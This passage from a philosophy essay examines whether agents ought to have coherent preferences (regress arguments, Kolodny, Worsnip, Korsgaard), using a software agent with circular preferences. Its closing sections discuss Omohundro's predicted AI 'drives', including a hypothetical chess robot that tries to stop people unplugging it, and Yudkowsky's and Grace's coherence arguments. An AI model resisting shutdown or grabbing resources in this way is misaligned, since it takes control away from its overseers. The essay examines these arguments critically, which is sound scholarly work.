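The best-known argument starts with the requirement to take the means to one's ends, which hardly anyone doubts. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) observe in *Practical Reason* that philosophers in Hume's tradition often accept only this requirement. Yet we criticise people who break it whether or not they want to comply, so Humeans seem to accept at least one objective norm.

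James Dreier developed the argument in "Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality" (1997). His version of the requirement is that if you desire something and believe that an action will get it for you, you ought to do the action. Suppose the software agent wants contract A and knows that it can get it by signing, but nothing in the agent turns its wants into actions. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

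1. The agent wants A and knows that signing is the means, but it isn't moved to sign.
2. Suppose that the requirement to take the means applies only to agents that want to comply with it.
3. The agent has no such want, so the requirement doesn't apply to it. The same goes for anything else it might want, so none of its ends can give it a reason to act.
4. Now give the agent the missing want. It wants to take the means to its ends, and signing would satisfy this want as well.
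5. But wants don't move this agent to take the means to satisfy them, and the new want is no exception. A further want to act on the new one would be just as idle, and so on forever.
6. So the requirement can't depend on a want to comply. It applies to agents whatever they want.

Dreier took the idea of the regress from Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles gets him to accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise adds this as a third premise and asks why he should now accept the conclusion. Achilles needs a fourth premise, then a fifth, and so on without end. People usually conclude that a rule for drawing conclusions can't be just another premise. Dreier applied the same reasoning to action and concluded that the means-end rule, which takes an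 agent from wants to actions, can't be just another want. He thought this gives the rule a special status, because without it nothing could count as a reason for an agent.

Suppose the software agent consists of a list of goals and a planner that turns the list into actions. If we delete the planner and add "do what the planner would have recommended" to the list, the program does nothing. If we put the planner back, the new line is unnecessary. So steps 4 and 5 seem right, because no entry in the list can replace the planner. But this doesn't show that the program ought to have a planner. Without one, it would be useless to an owner who wanted computing time, but that is a fact about what the owner wants.

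In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Christine Korsgaard criticised both Humeans and rationalists. Rationalists think the requirement is true independently of anyone's desires, but their view faces a similar regress. Suppose we add the sentence "You ought to take the means to your ends" to the agent's beliefs. Without the planner, this belief would have no more effect on what the agent does than the extra want did. If the regress counts against basing the requirement on a want, it should count equally against basing it on a truth the agent knows.

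A rationalist can answer that the requirement may hold even if the agent isn't moved by it. *Korsgaard on Hypothetical Imperatives* (2006) defends rationalists who don't derive reasons from the agent's own will, and denies that "why should I care about performing the means to my ends?" is a serious worry. This is a fair answer, but Humeans can also hold that the agent's desire for A gives it a reason to sign, even though the agent isn't moved. The regress concerns what it takes to move an agent, and neither side has to explain authority in those terms.

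Step 6 also omits a way of rejecting step 2. The requirement to sign might depend on the want for A, rather than on a separate want to comply with a general principle. Stephen Finlay defends such a view in *Against All Reason*. He thinks that it must be reasonable to expect agents to comply with a genuine norm of means and ends, and possible for them to violate it. He finds no interpretation that meets both conditions.

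The software agent shows that ends raise the same problem as preferences. If having an end includes being disposed to act on it, the agent without a planner has no ends and so violates no requirement. If an end is only an entry in a list, it is unclear why we should expect the agent to act on it. Finlay concludes that there is no general norm, and that each desire creates its own requirement to pursue the means. On his view, the regress does not begin, and an agent that desires nothing is under no requirement.

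Korsgaard argues instead that nothing can require us to take the means to our ends unless there are also principles that direct us to adopt certain ends. If she is right, the software agent's preference for A doesn't by itself oblige it to do anything. We would first need to know whether there is any reason to want what A provides, and coherence requirements can't settle that.

### Does the argument reach the axioms?

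Even if the argument showed that the means-end requirement has authority, it wouldn't show the same for transitivity. An agent with circular preferences has a working planner and still acts on what it wants. When it holds A and a trader offers it C, it makes the swap because it prefers C.

The cyclic agent also doesn't face the regress. Suppose we give it a want to have transitive preferences. Its planner can work out that reversing the preference for C over A would satisfy this want, and the agent can then reverse it. An extra want didn't help the agent without a planner, because that agent couldn't act on any want. The cyclic agent can, so a want to be coherent can lead it to correct its preferences, at least if that want isn't part of another cycle. The regress argument therefore doesn't rule out the view that transitivity is merely a hypothetical requirement.

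An agent can also violate the other axioms and still act to get what it prefers. An agent that violates completeness because it can't compare A with B can still take steps to get A rather than A with a surcharge. Someone who prefers a sure million to a gamble in a way that violates independence can still be very efficient at getting the sure million. And someone who violates continuity by refusing to accept any chance of death for a second candy bar can still walk to the shop for the first one.

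Wallace and Kiesewetter similarly point out that agents who are trying to satisfy their strongest current desires can still violate completeness or transitivity. Decision theory's claim to tell people what they ought to do therefore depends on how plausible its axioms are, and these may be more open to dispute than they look. They also mention apparently rational people who settle for an option that is good enough, or who care more about avoiding bad outcomes than expected utility theory allows, and all of these people still take means to their ends.

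One might try considering all of an agent's ends together. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a broader Humean view on which practical reason coordinates the pursuit of everything a person wants, so a desire for leisure might have to give way to professional success. Perhaps an agent can't coordinate its ends without ranking its options consistently.

But the software agent already coordinates speed, reliability and price by counting wins. To say that it does this badly, we have to assume that its preferences should follow some overall value of each contract, which already implies that they should be transitive. An agent without some coherence might not have preferences at all, but that is an argument about what preferences are, and it doesn't rely on the regress.

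### Kolodny's challenge

Kolodny's question "Why be rational?" applies even to the requirement to take the means to one's ends. He doubts that anyone has a reason to be coherent as such, beyond their reasons for particular beliefs, intentions and preferences. Some of his doubts come from bootstrapping, but others would remain even if every requirement had wide scope.

One could answer him by naming something that coherence is good for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several suggestions, including being an agent, governing oneself and being interpretable by other people. For a suggestion to work, incoherence must always interfere with it, and there must always be a reason to have it. According to the entry, nobody has yet shown that any suggestion meets both conditions. Interpretability, for example, seems to fail the first in the case of the software agent. An owner who knows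 that the agent counts wins can predict and explain every choice it makes between two contracts.

Kolodny finds it fetishistic to value coherence for its own sake. He adds that a reason to be coherent would have no role in deliberation. When the agent compares A with C, it considers their speed, reliability and price. Preferring A would make its preferences transitive, but, like a bribe for preferring A, this has nothing to do with how good A is. If its circle of preferences had run the other way, the same concern for transitivity could have led it to prefer C.

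Kolodny still has to explain why irrationality seems like a failing, which he does with what he calls the transparency account. On this account, the one basic requirement of rationality is to do what you believe you have conclusive reason to do. Suppose someone believes they have conclusive reason to see a doctor but doesn't go. Telling them that this is irrational has force for them because it draws their attention to a reason they think they have. If they are healthy, they may have no such reason. The requirement has no authority of its own, and only seems to have it because they believe they have a reason to go.

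This account gives odd results for the cyclic agent. If the agent has no beliefs about reasons, rationality requires nothing of it, so it may keep its cyclic preferences. If it believes that winning on two criteria out of three is a conclusive reason to prefer a contract, rationality requires it to have all three of its preferences, which together form the cycle. If it also believes that it has conclusive reason to avoid cycles, it can't do everything rationality requires.

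Kolodny could accept this and say that people only imagine that circular preferences are irrational as such. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more general objection that many kinds of incoherence don't seem to involve any belief about reasons. It also reports that his account has trouble explaining what people mean when they call someone else irrational. An engineer who calls the agent's ranking irrational isn't telling us what the agent believes about its reasons.

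Nicholas Southwood objects that the transparency account explains away the authority of rationality rather than defending it. According to Way, Southwood thinks the account does this by turning claims about what rationality requires into descriptions of people's beliefs. Kolodny would probably agree that the account doesn't defend rationality's authority, since he says that rationality only appears to have it.

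Way considers a similar account that may avoid this result. Suppose you believe your glass contains gin, but it contains petrol. You have no reason to take a sip, although it may be rational to take one. On the transparency account, the sip would be rational because you believe you have a reason to take it. On the alternative, which Derek Parfit and Mark Schroeder defend, it would be rational because you believe the glass contains gin, and if that were true, you would have a reason to take a sip. On this view, rationality requires whatever you would have conclusive reason to do if your beliefs were true.

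Way argues that this connects rationality to reasons, even though you may have no reason to do what rationality requires. The sceptic about reasons he describes can accept that people believe they have reasons, but not that gin in a glass would ever be a reason.

Suppose the software agent correctly believes that its owner needs a calculation finished tonight and that only A is fast enough. Then rationality requires it to prefer A to C, which breaks the circle. If its beliefs don't favour any of the contracts, it doesn't have to do anything. The circle itself makes no difference in either case. The agent would have had to prefer A to C tonight even if all its other preferences had been coherent.

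### Reasons to avoid the combination

Southwood's own answer to Kolodny is that we have a reason to avoid every incoherent combination of attitudes because rationality forbids it. He doesn't derive this reason from anything else. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people often support this kind of answer by comparing it with H. A. Prichard's reply to those who ask why they should be moral. Prichard thought it was a mistake to look for a justification of morality outside morality.

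On this view, the software agent ought to stop holding its three preferences together, even though they do it no harm. It could adopt any of the six consistent rankings. How much trouble it should go to depends on how strong the reason to change is, which the view leaves open. If the reason is weak, the expense of reprogramming the agent might outweigh it.

John Brunero objects that the authority of coherence isn't self-evident, as Prichard thought the authority of morality was. This objection seems especially strong for circular preferences. Most people who notice that they believe both a claim and its negation feel pressure to give up one of the beliefs. But someone who agrees with Temkin about transitivity needn't feel any such pressure about circular preferences. If the only support for the requirement is that it is obvious, its defenders have little to say to that person.

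Broome is more cautious than Southwood. He distinguishes two meanings of "rationality requires transitive preferences". It could mean that nobody is fully rational without them, or that rationality includes a rule against violating transitivity. The first claim is much weaker. *The Normativity of Rationality, by Benjamin Kiesewetter*, a review in the journal *Mind*, points out that being alive is also a requirement of rationality in the first sense, although nobody breaks a rule of rationality by dying.

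Broome believes that there are rules of rationality. In *Rationality through Reasoning* (2013), he says he thinks they probably give people a reason to follow them, though he has no proof. If he is right, the software agent has broken a rule and probably has a reason to revise its preferences.

In *Fitting Things Together* (2021), Alex Worsnip thinks that coherence and responding to reasons are both genuine kinds of rationality, and that neither reduces to the other. He also thinks that if a combination of attitudes is incoherent, that is a reason to treat it as off limits when deliberating. This helps with Kolodny's point about deliberation, because coherence no longer has to compete with speed and price as a reason for preferring A. It limits the rankings the agent should consider, and speed, reliability and price can decide between them.

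For the software agent, this means excluding the circle, its reverse and any other intransitive pattern, then choosing from the remaining rankings. An agent that never deliberates about its preferences would have no occasion to do this. If it just computes each comparison when its owner asks for one, any duty to deliberate would seem to fall on whoever chose the rule for making comparisons.

### Incoherence as a sign of error

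Some philosophers think that reasons derive from coherence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Smith and Julia Markovits hold roughly that you have reason to do what you would want to do if your attitudes were fully coherent. This would answer Kolodny's question, because there would be no reasons independent of coherence. But Eric Sampson objects that there is usually more than one way to become coherent. The software agent would sign A under two of the six rankings, B under two others and C under the remaining two. So either it has no particular reason to sign any of them, or it has a reason to sign each.

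In *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), Benjamin Kiesewetter argues that when we rightly criticise people as irrational, they must have had decisive reason not to do what they did. He agrees with Kolodny that there is no reason to be coherent as such. He instead explains the criticism by arguing that incoherence guarantees that at least one of a person's attitudes goes against the reasons available to them. For example, someone with contradictory beliefs can't have enough evidence for both.

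Similarly, if two clocks show different times, at least one of them must be wrong. The reason to adjust a clock is that it shows the wrong time, not that it differs from the other. Setting both to the same wrong time would make them match without making either correct.

Suppose the owner needs speed above all. The software agent's mistake is then its preference for C over A, which it ought to reverse. It could also become coherent by reversing its preference for A over B instead. Its ranking would then be B, C, A, with the fastest contract at the bottom. On Southwood's view, this would satisfy the requirement of coherence. On Kiesewetter's, it would make things worse, since the agent would have two wrong preferences instead of one.

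This works only if the circle really does guarantee that at least one of the three preferences is mistaken, which Temkin would deny.

A problem also arises if the agent's reasons leave it free to prefer either contract in each pair, because each of its preferences is then permissible even though together they form a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case involving degrees of belief. In that case, your evidence allows you to be either 60% or 61% confident in a claim, and so either 40% or 39% confident in its negation. If you are 61% confident in the claim and 40% confident in its negation, your evidence allows each attitude, but they add up to 101%.

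Kiesewetter faces the same difficulty with means and ends, since an agent may be free to pursue an end or not. He replies that someone who intends an end but not the means usually has decisive reason to make up their mind, because otherwise they risk wasting effort on something they won't achieve. The cyclic agent might likewise have a reason to settle on a ranking if it would otherwise keep paying for swaps. But it doesn't have this reason when nobody offers it swaps.

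The reviewer in *Mind* also objects that a set of attitudes can guarantee a mistake in a way that is very hard to see. Suppose an agent has preferences over hundreds of contracts, and the only circle runs through forty of them. At least one preference may have to be wrong, but it would be harsh to call the agent irrational for not noticing. The reviewer suggests that Kiesewetter might do better to give up the idea that incoherence makes people irrational. A circle would then only be a sign that something else had gone wrong.

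Maria Lasonen-Aarnio offers another explanation of what might have gone wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that incoherence is irrational when it results from a bad disposition that interferes with responding competently to reasons. The software agent is disposed to count wins without considering how large they are. If A's supplier cut its price until A was the cheapest contract, A would beat both of the others on speed and price, and the agent's preferences would no longer be circular. But the agent would still choose by counting wins, so it would prefer B to C even if C were only a second slower, slightly less reliable, and half the price.

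## Coherence as a condition of having preferences at all

Suppose an engineer replaces the software agent's rule for comparing contracts with a random number generator. The agent now chooses contract A over contract C in the morning and C over A at noon, and names a different favourite each time its owner asks. It seems to have no preferences at all, rather than incoherent ones.

According to the constitutive claim, some degree of coherence is part of what it is to have preferences, or to be an agent. If so, coherence applies to every agent, whatever it wants, and showing this requires neither a regress argument nor an answer to Kolodny. But this is a claim about what preferences are, so it doesn't establish what an agent ought to do without a further argument.

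### Working out what someone prefers

Donald Davidson, who co-wrote the 1955 paper that contained the first money pump, came to think that we can interpret people only if we assume they are largely rational. In "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974), he doubted that we could say clearly what should convince us that someone preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A at the same time. In his view, we ascribe a preference by fitting it into a pattern with the person's behaviour and other attitudes. We can make sense of an occasional lapse because the rest of the pattern holds, but the more lapses there are, the less reason we have to ascribe attitudes to the person at all.

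In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip describes Tim, who intends to drink a beer and heads for the fridge. We conclude that he believes there is beer in it. Unless we assume that his attitudes fit together, he might just as well believe that the fridge is empty and the only beer is in the garage. We don't need to assume that his reasons are good. He may be relying on a vague memory and missing a child support hearing.

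David Lewis thought that interpretation requires more than coherence. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), he imagined trying to work out what a man called Karl believes and wants from all the physical facts about him. The answer should make sense of Karl's behaviour and also give him attitudes that would be reasonable for someone with his history. Lewis later explained why behaviour isn't enough. Someone who looks after their health may want a long life. Or they may want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want a life lasting an even number of weeks. Either desire can fit everything the person does, and we ascribe the first because the second is bizarre.

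Lewis's extra condition would exclude the twitching creature, whose behaviour fits a utility function that nobody could reasonably have. But it relies on judgements about what it is reasonable to want, which the Humean hoped to avoid. Worsnip objects to interpreting people on the assumption that they do what they have most reason to do, since people are very bad at doing so. Lewis can accept this objection, because an interpreter can rule out the clause about Mondays without assuming that Karl usually does what he ought to do.

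Davidson's doubt seems to have some force against the software agent with circular preferences. The agent's win-counting rule already explains its choices, so saying that it also *prefers* the contracts it signs adds little.

### Preferences in full view

In his own version of the constitutive claim, Worsnip defines a set of attitudes as incoherent if it is part of what those attitudes are that anyone who holds them is disposed to give up at least one under conditions of full transparency. Under these conditions, the agent knows and consciously believes that it has the attitudes, without self-deception or a divided mind. The agent doesn't have to believe that the attitudes violate any requirement.

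He describes a philosopher deciding how to spend a Saturday. The philosopher prefers working on his article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, because the article seems important by comparison and he can work on it in his pajamas. He prefers volunteering to watching television, because it would be callous to choose something so trivial instead. But he prefers television to the article, because the article is hard work and not morally required. He can keep all three preferences as long as he considers the options two at a time.

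If an agent with three circular preferences announced them all with every option clearly in mind, Worsnip says, it would sound like a joke. The agent would feel pressure to change one of them. If the agent didn't change any, Worsnip would say that some of them weren't overall preferences, only desires that carry some weight. So circular preferences are possible, but they tend to last only while the agent isn't considering them together.

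Suppose an engineer gives the software agent a complete record of its three preferences, and the agent goes on counting wins as before. If the record makes the agent's attitudes fully transparent to it, then on Worsnip's account the agent doesn't have three overall preferences.

Temkin might object that a thoughtful person could knowingly hold all three preferences, because different features matter in different comparisons. Worsnip discusses a similar objection about people who believe that some contradictions are true. He answers that any theory of belief will imply that some people misdescribe their own beliefs. He adds that if you can easily make sense of someone who knowingly believes a contradiction, you probably don't think that person is incoherent. These replies protect his definition but prevent it from settling the dispute about transitivity, because Temkin can say that circular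 preferences aren't incoherent, and a critic can say that he doesn't really have the preferences he reports.

The account gives less support to some of the other axioms. Someone who can't compare an apple with an orange may be fully aware of this and feel no pressure to rank them, so a preferential gap isn't incoherent on this test. Allais's pattern of preferences also passes, since many people see nothing wrong with it. An agent could therefore have preferences in Worsnip's sense without being an as-if maximiser of expected utility.

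Weakness of will is a problem for the account, because people can be fully aware that they ought to do something and still not intend to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the account seem to have to deny either that this happens or that it is irrational. Worsnip replies that the disposition to give up an attitude can be stronger or weaker, so incoherence comes in degrees. In *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence*, Daoust (2023) counts at least 25 requirements that philosophers have proposed, and still doubts that the account can unify them.

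Worsnip takes no position on whether anyone has a reason to be coherent. He says he would be content overall if a critic accepted his account but refused to call coherence a requirement.

### Turning the description into a norm

Christine Korsgaard thinks that what something is can determine how it ought to be. A house is a thing that gives shelter. A leaking roof makes it a worse house, whatever further goals anyone has. If it gives no shelter at all, it is hardly a house. We use the same standard to judge whether something is a house and whether it is a good one.

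She applies this to agency in *Self-Constitution* (2009), arguing that we make ourselves into agents by acting. Garnett, reviewing the book, explains that on this view anyone trying to act is already trying to conform to the principles of practical reason. Fix, in *The Error Condition*, uses arithmetic to illustrate the general idea that what you are doing determines what counts as doing it correctly. The correct answer is 54 if you are adding 36 and 18, but 2 if you are dividing 36 by 18.

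One could similarly argue that preferences are for choosing between options. The software agent's ranking can't select a contract when all three are available, so it would be defective in much the way a leaky house is. But someone would have to show that the agent's preferences are for this. If its owner only ever offers it two contracts, it can always choose, and the rule does everything the owner needs.

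Even if agents need some coherence, it doesn't follow that they have reason to remove every incoherence. Suppose an agent's preferences over hundreds of contracts are consistent, except for three contracts that it prefers in a circle. It is still an agent despite the circle, so the need to remain one gives it no reason to remove the circle. Korsgaard's argument therefore also has to assume that the circle makes it worse *as an agent*. Lindeman argues that existing theories of this kind are committed to a threshold, and that this creates serious problems for them.

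### Why be an agent?

David Enoch argues that even if something must meet certain standards to count as an agent, it doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to meet them. He imagines a "shmagent", something as similar to an agent as possible that lacks whatever is essential to agency. If someone tells the shmagent that agents must be coherent, it can reply that it is happy to be a shmagent. In the same way, the rules of chess determine what counts as playing chess, but they don't give you a reason to play chess instead of a similar game with different rules.

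A common reply is that we can't quit being agents the way we can quit playing chess. As Garnett explains Korsgaard's view, we can't avoid acting, because whatever results from a choice is an action. Someone who decides to stop being an agent is still making a choice. But Enoch's supporters can answer that being unable to leave a game doesn't give you a reason to play it well.

*The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers have considerably overestimated the shmagency objection because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's standards comes from. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* replies more simply that agency might give agents reasons to act even if there is no reason to be an agent. Why someone should be an agent would then be a different question from what they should do as one.

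An engineer could turn the software agent into a shmagent by removing whatever makes it an agent. This doesn't refute the claim that the agent can't choose to stop being an agent. Other people can also take away a person's agency, for example with an anaesthetic, and nobody thinks this possibility frees the person from requirements while they are awake. So if the reply works for humans, it seems to work for a machine that others can rebuild, as long as the machine is an agent.

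But the reply doesn't settle whether the engineer should build an agent. The engineer can easily decide not to make the machine an agent, even though they can't escape their own agency. Whether to make it one is an ordinary design question, and the answer depends on what they want the machine to do and what else they have reason to care about.

### The possibility of error

Fix uses examples like gravity and traffic laws to distinguish descriptive principles, which exceptions falsify, from normative ones, which agents can violate. If an apple released from a tree floated upward, we would have misstated the law of gravity, but a driver who keeps to the left in the United States doesn't show that we have misstated the traffic laws. Under the resulting test, which Fix calls the error condition, a principle is a norm for my action only if I can err with respect to it.

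One objection to the constitutive claim is that if nothing with circular preferences could count as having preferences, nobody could violate transitivity, so transitivity would not be a requirement on anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some sceptics use this argument to deny that there are any genuine requirements of coherence. Davidson can reply that he only requires people to be *largely* rational, and Worsnip can reply that people violate transitivity when they don't attend to all their preferences at once.

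Even so, some agents might be unable to violate the requirement, just as Kant's holy will can't fail to do what reason recommends. Kant thought no imperatives apply to such a will, and they may not apply to some machines either.

Suppose an engineer builds an agent that stores one number for each contract, uses these numbers to calculate the expected utility of every lottery, and always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Its preferences can't form a cycle, because no option can have a higher expected utility than itself. As long as the agent works properly, the four axioms describe its preferences. Telling it to have transitive preferences would be pointless, because its design already guarantees them.

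Suppose another agent stores a separate verdict for every pair of options, and the verdicts all happen to match the first agent's ranking. The two agents have the same preferences and make the same choices, but changing a single verdict could make the second agent's preferences cyclic. Transitivity could be a norm for the second agent even if it merely describes the first. The representation theorem assigns both agents the same utilities, so we can't use it to tell which kind of agent we have.

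Whether the first agent is really exempt depends on how we understand the error condition. Douglas Lavin, whose work Fix discusses, distinguishes three readings:

- On the logical reading, some possible agent must be able to violate the principle. The agent that counts wins violates transitivity, so transitivity can be a norm for the first agent too.
- On the weak imperatival reading, the agent itself must be able to violate it, for whatever reason. A false belief about the facts would do.
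- On the strong imperatival reading, the agent itself must be able to violate it through a mistake in its practical thinking.

Korsgaard seems to accept an imperatival reading, since she says that imperatives are for beings who may follow them or not. Lavin argues that this doesn't fit her view of agency. If being an agent consists partly in being able to follow a principle and partly in being able to violate it, we can't conclude that agents are committed to following it. Fix develops the objection by arguing that if following and violating principles are both things that agents do, the principle of agency seems to be "comply or deviate", which is impossible to violate.

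His solution is to treat an error as an activity done badly, not as a separate activity. Someone who adds 36 and 18 and gets 2 is still adding, not exercising an ability to get sums wrong. On this view, the standard comes from the activity, and error is possible because someone can do the activity imperfectly.

Fix also distinguishes capacities, which can be exercised well or badly, from vulnerabilities, which can't. Walking is a capacity, while being liable to explode when a bomb goes off is a vulnerability. If a power surge makes the number-storing agent sign C over A, this looks more like a vulnerability than an error in how it forms preferences.

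### Breaking a requirement and merely failing a test

A clock that runs ten minutes slow fails a test that clocks ought to pass, and its owner may have a reason to reset it, but we don't think the clock is obliged to correct itself. Likewise, the software agent that counts wins violates transitivity, but it seems only to fail a test, because it never considers its three preferences together and cannot change them.

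The agent would presumably need attitudes to be subject to the requirement, because coherence requirements concern how attitudes fit together. Some philosophers restrict these requirements to attitudes that respond to judgement, such as beliefs and intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that perceptions don't qualify. If the software agent's rankings are only entries in a table, they may not qualify either.

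The agent would also need some access to its attitudes. In *The Activity of Reason*, Korsgaard observes that we call people rational when their beliefs and actions conform to rational principles, or when they consciously guide their deliberation by those principles. Conforming doesn't require such access, since even a clock can conform to a standard of accuracy. But an agent can't guide its deliberation by transitivity unless it has some way of telling what it prefers.

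Finally, it would need to be able to revise its attitudes. Besides the error condition, Fix accepts a success condition, under which a principle is a norm for my action only if I can succeed in following it. By this test, transitivity isn't a norm for an agent whose designers have fixed all three of its circular preferences. Wallace and Kiesewetter note that philosophers disagree about whether practical reasoning ends in a belief, an intention or an action, but they think all sides should agree that practical reason involves some capacity to modify our intentions.

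Access to preferences and the power to revise them aren't enough to create an obligation to make them coherent. A database could store an agent's rankings, search them for cycles and delete an entry whenever it found one. It is hard to believe that the database would be obliged to do this, presumably because the rankings aren't its own attitudes.

Fix makes the more restrictive claim that only organisms have capacities, which would exclude every machine. He contrasts organisms with rocks, but a calculator is a harder case because, unlike a rock, it can go wrong, for example by displaying 2 as the sum of 36 and 18. One could reply that it goes wrong only by the standards of its makers and users, which would put it in the same category as the clock.

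### Attitudes in language models

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have attitudes. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether these systems have beliefs, desires and intentions, and divide the question in two: whether they have internal representations, and whether they have dispositions to act. They draw on research into the models' internal workings to argue that language models satisfy key conditions of several leading theories of representation. But a system could represent the speed and price of every contract without preferring any of them, so whether it has dispositions to act matters at least as much to whether it has preferences.

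*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that a model's outputs could have literal meanings only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, which it can't plausibly have. If this is right, a model that prints "I prefer A to C" and later "I prefer C to A" hasn't contradicted itself, because neither sentence literally means anything when the model produces it. Its outputs also couldn't report its preferences, even if it had some.

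In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) start from the constitutive claim that thinkers are by nature rational and apply it to ChatGPT. They argue that if ChatGPT thinks, it isn't rational, because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence, and they conclude that it doesn't think. If their claim about evidence depends on how well ChatGPT performs, someone would have to check it again for later systems. Their argument also requires thinkers to respond correctly to evidence, not just to be coherent. Worsnip could accept that ChatGPT handles evidence badly but deny that this shows anything about whether it thinks, because he holds that we can interpret agents without assuming that they respond correctly to their reasons.

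Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reject the argument for a different reason. They suggest that if language models think at all, they probably do so only by association, which is neither rational nor irrational. If such thinking is possible, thinkers needn't be rational by nature. Having preferences might still require some coherence, but showing that a model thinks wouldn't show that it has any preferences that the axioms could apply to.

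## From requirements to predictions about trained systems

Most writers on AI who appeal to coherence predict that advanced systems will have coherent preferences, or will at least behave as if they did. Philosophers mostly debate a different claim, that agents ought to have coherent preferences, which neither entails the prediction nor follows from it.

If companies scrap every software agent that loses money to traders, the agents still in service after a few years will probably have transitive preferences over the contracts that traders offer. This would happen even if Kolodny were right that nobody has a reason to be coherent as such, because the companies look only at their accounts. If Southwood is right that every agent has a reason to avoid incoherent preferences, the agent that counts wins could go on counting wins for as long as its owner kept it, because nothing in its program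 responds to that reason.

An obligation could support a prediction if a system, or the people who built it, recognised the obligation and acted on it. The best-known predictions rely instead on the losses that incoherence causes.

### Omohundro's vulnerabilities

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company worked on self-improving software, made the prediction in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). He granted that it is hard to argue that an AI system that evolved in some complicated way will obey a particular set of axioms. He thought there was a much stronger argument that disobeying them puts the system at a disadvantage. So he restated the case for the axioms in terms of vulnerabilities, which use up an agent's resources without any benefit from the agent's own perspective. For example, an agent with circular preferences about which city to be in will waste time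 and energy driving in circles.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost any goal takes resources to achieve, so an agent has an incentive to remove its vulnerabilities.
2. Evolution and economic competition remove only the vulnerabilities that actually cause losses. A self-improving system can inspect its own structure and remove the others in advance.
3. An agent without vulnerabilities must behave as if it maximised expected utility.
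4. For almost any goal, such an agent does better if it keeps running and has more resources, so it will tend to resist shutdown and acquire resources.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called the resulting tendencies "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gave the example of a chess-playing robot that tries to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't play chess when it is off.

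Thornley, writing as EJT, found no theorem to support the claim in step 3. An agent with preferential gaps can avoid dominated strategies by remembering the options it has turned down. If such an agent searched itself for vulnerabilities, it would have no reason to remove the gaps.

Step 4 needs an assumption about goals, because an agent that ranked being switched off above everything else could be coherent. Omohundro partly allowed for this, saying that an agent need not follow a drive that its explicit goals contradict, though not following it has an economic cost.

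It also matters whose standards determine what counts as a loss. Omohundro described a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. He saw this as a vulnerability in the bird's preferences, noting that the bird wasn't producing more offspring. But that measures the loss by what natural selection favours. If the bird wanted to confront every rival it saw, it may have had no reason of its own to stop.

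### Appearing coherent to us

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, developed the argument further in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), where he asks why an artificial intelligence would care that expected utility is popular with academics. In one example, a hospital administrator named Robert has $100 million to spend and cares only about how many lives he saves. If Robert pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three, he could save more lives by moving the money. So if he is saving as many as he can, his choices must fit some consistent price for a life, apart from complications when an option costs more than he has left. Yudkowsky adds that Robert may never have thought of a price.

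Robert's preferences are complete from the start, since he ranks every result by a single total. Another example in the essay has two goods. Alice begins with 8 apples and 1 orange and makes three trades:

| Trade | Apples afterwards | Oranges afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Alice has lost three apples and gained nothing. Yudkowsky concludes that to avoid such losses she must trade as if each fruit had a consistent relative value. But she could avoid this loss even if she couldn't compare apples with oranges. She would only have to refuse the last trade, because it leaves her with less than she started with.

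Yudkowsky makes a more guarded prediction in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. Perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent, so he claims only that people won't be able to predict a specific, large incoherence in a sufficiently optimised agent. If people can work out in advance that the agent will pay for a pointless round trip, the agent can presumably work it out too. The lost money gives the agent or its programmers a reason to prevent the trip, even if nobody objects to it as irrational.

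He lists several ways in which the prediction could fail:

- The process that produces the agent might overlook some kind of incoherence, and the agent itself might tolerate it.
- An incoherence might do so little damage that removing it isn't worth even a tiny amount of computation.
- Some unusual designs might be highly optimised and still depart from the usual theory, or there might be a better theory that nobody has found.
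- Developers might make a system powerful by running fixed algorithms on a great deal of hardware, and then prevent it from improving itself.

Yudkowsky elsewhere gave a 75% probability that any agent powerful enough to matter to humanity's survival will have been through strong and general optimisation. He also advised developers not to make their safety plans depend on an advanced agent being coherent.

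### What would remove the incoherence?

Grace points out that arguments can't reshape an incoherent creature by themselves, and identifies three routes by which incoherence might disappear:

- The agent notices that its preferences conflict and corrects them.
- A designer or a selection procedure makes the agent more coherent.
- Coherent agents have an advantage in competition with incoherent ones.

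*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) sets out several conditions that must hold for an agent to correct its incoherent preferences. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence and change its preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the correction a priority, and the prospect of loss must motivate the agent to become coherent.

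The last condition may not always hold. Suppose the software agent with circular preferences has paid $3 for three swaps and ended up with A again. It prefers A to A with $3 less, which suggests that something went wrong. But it also thinks each swap was worth its price, so it could instead conclude that the whole series was a good deal. Grace says in a footnote that it isn't clear to her that a genuinely incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards. She guesses that such creatures often do want to in practice, which is all her argument about behaviour requires.

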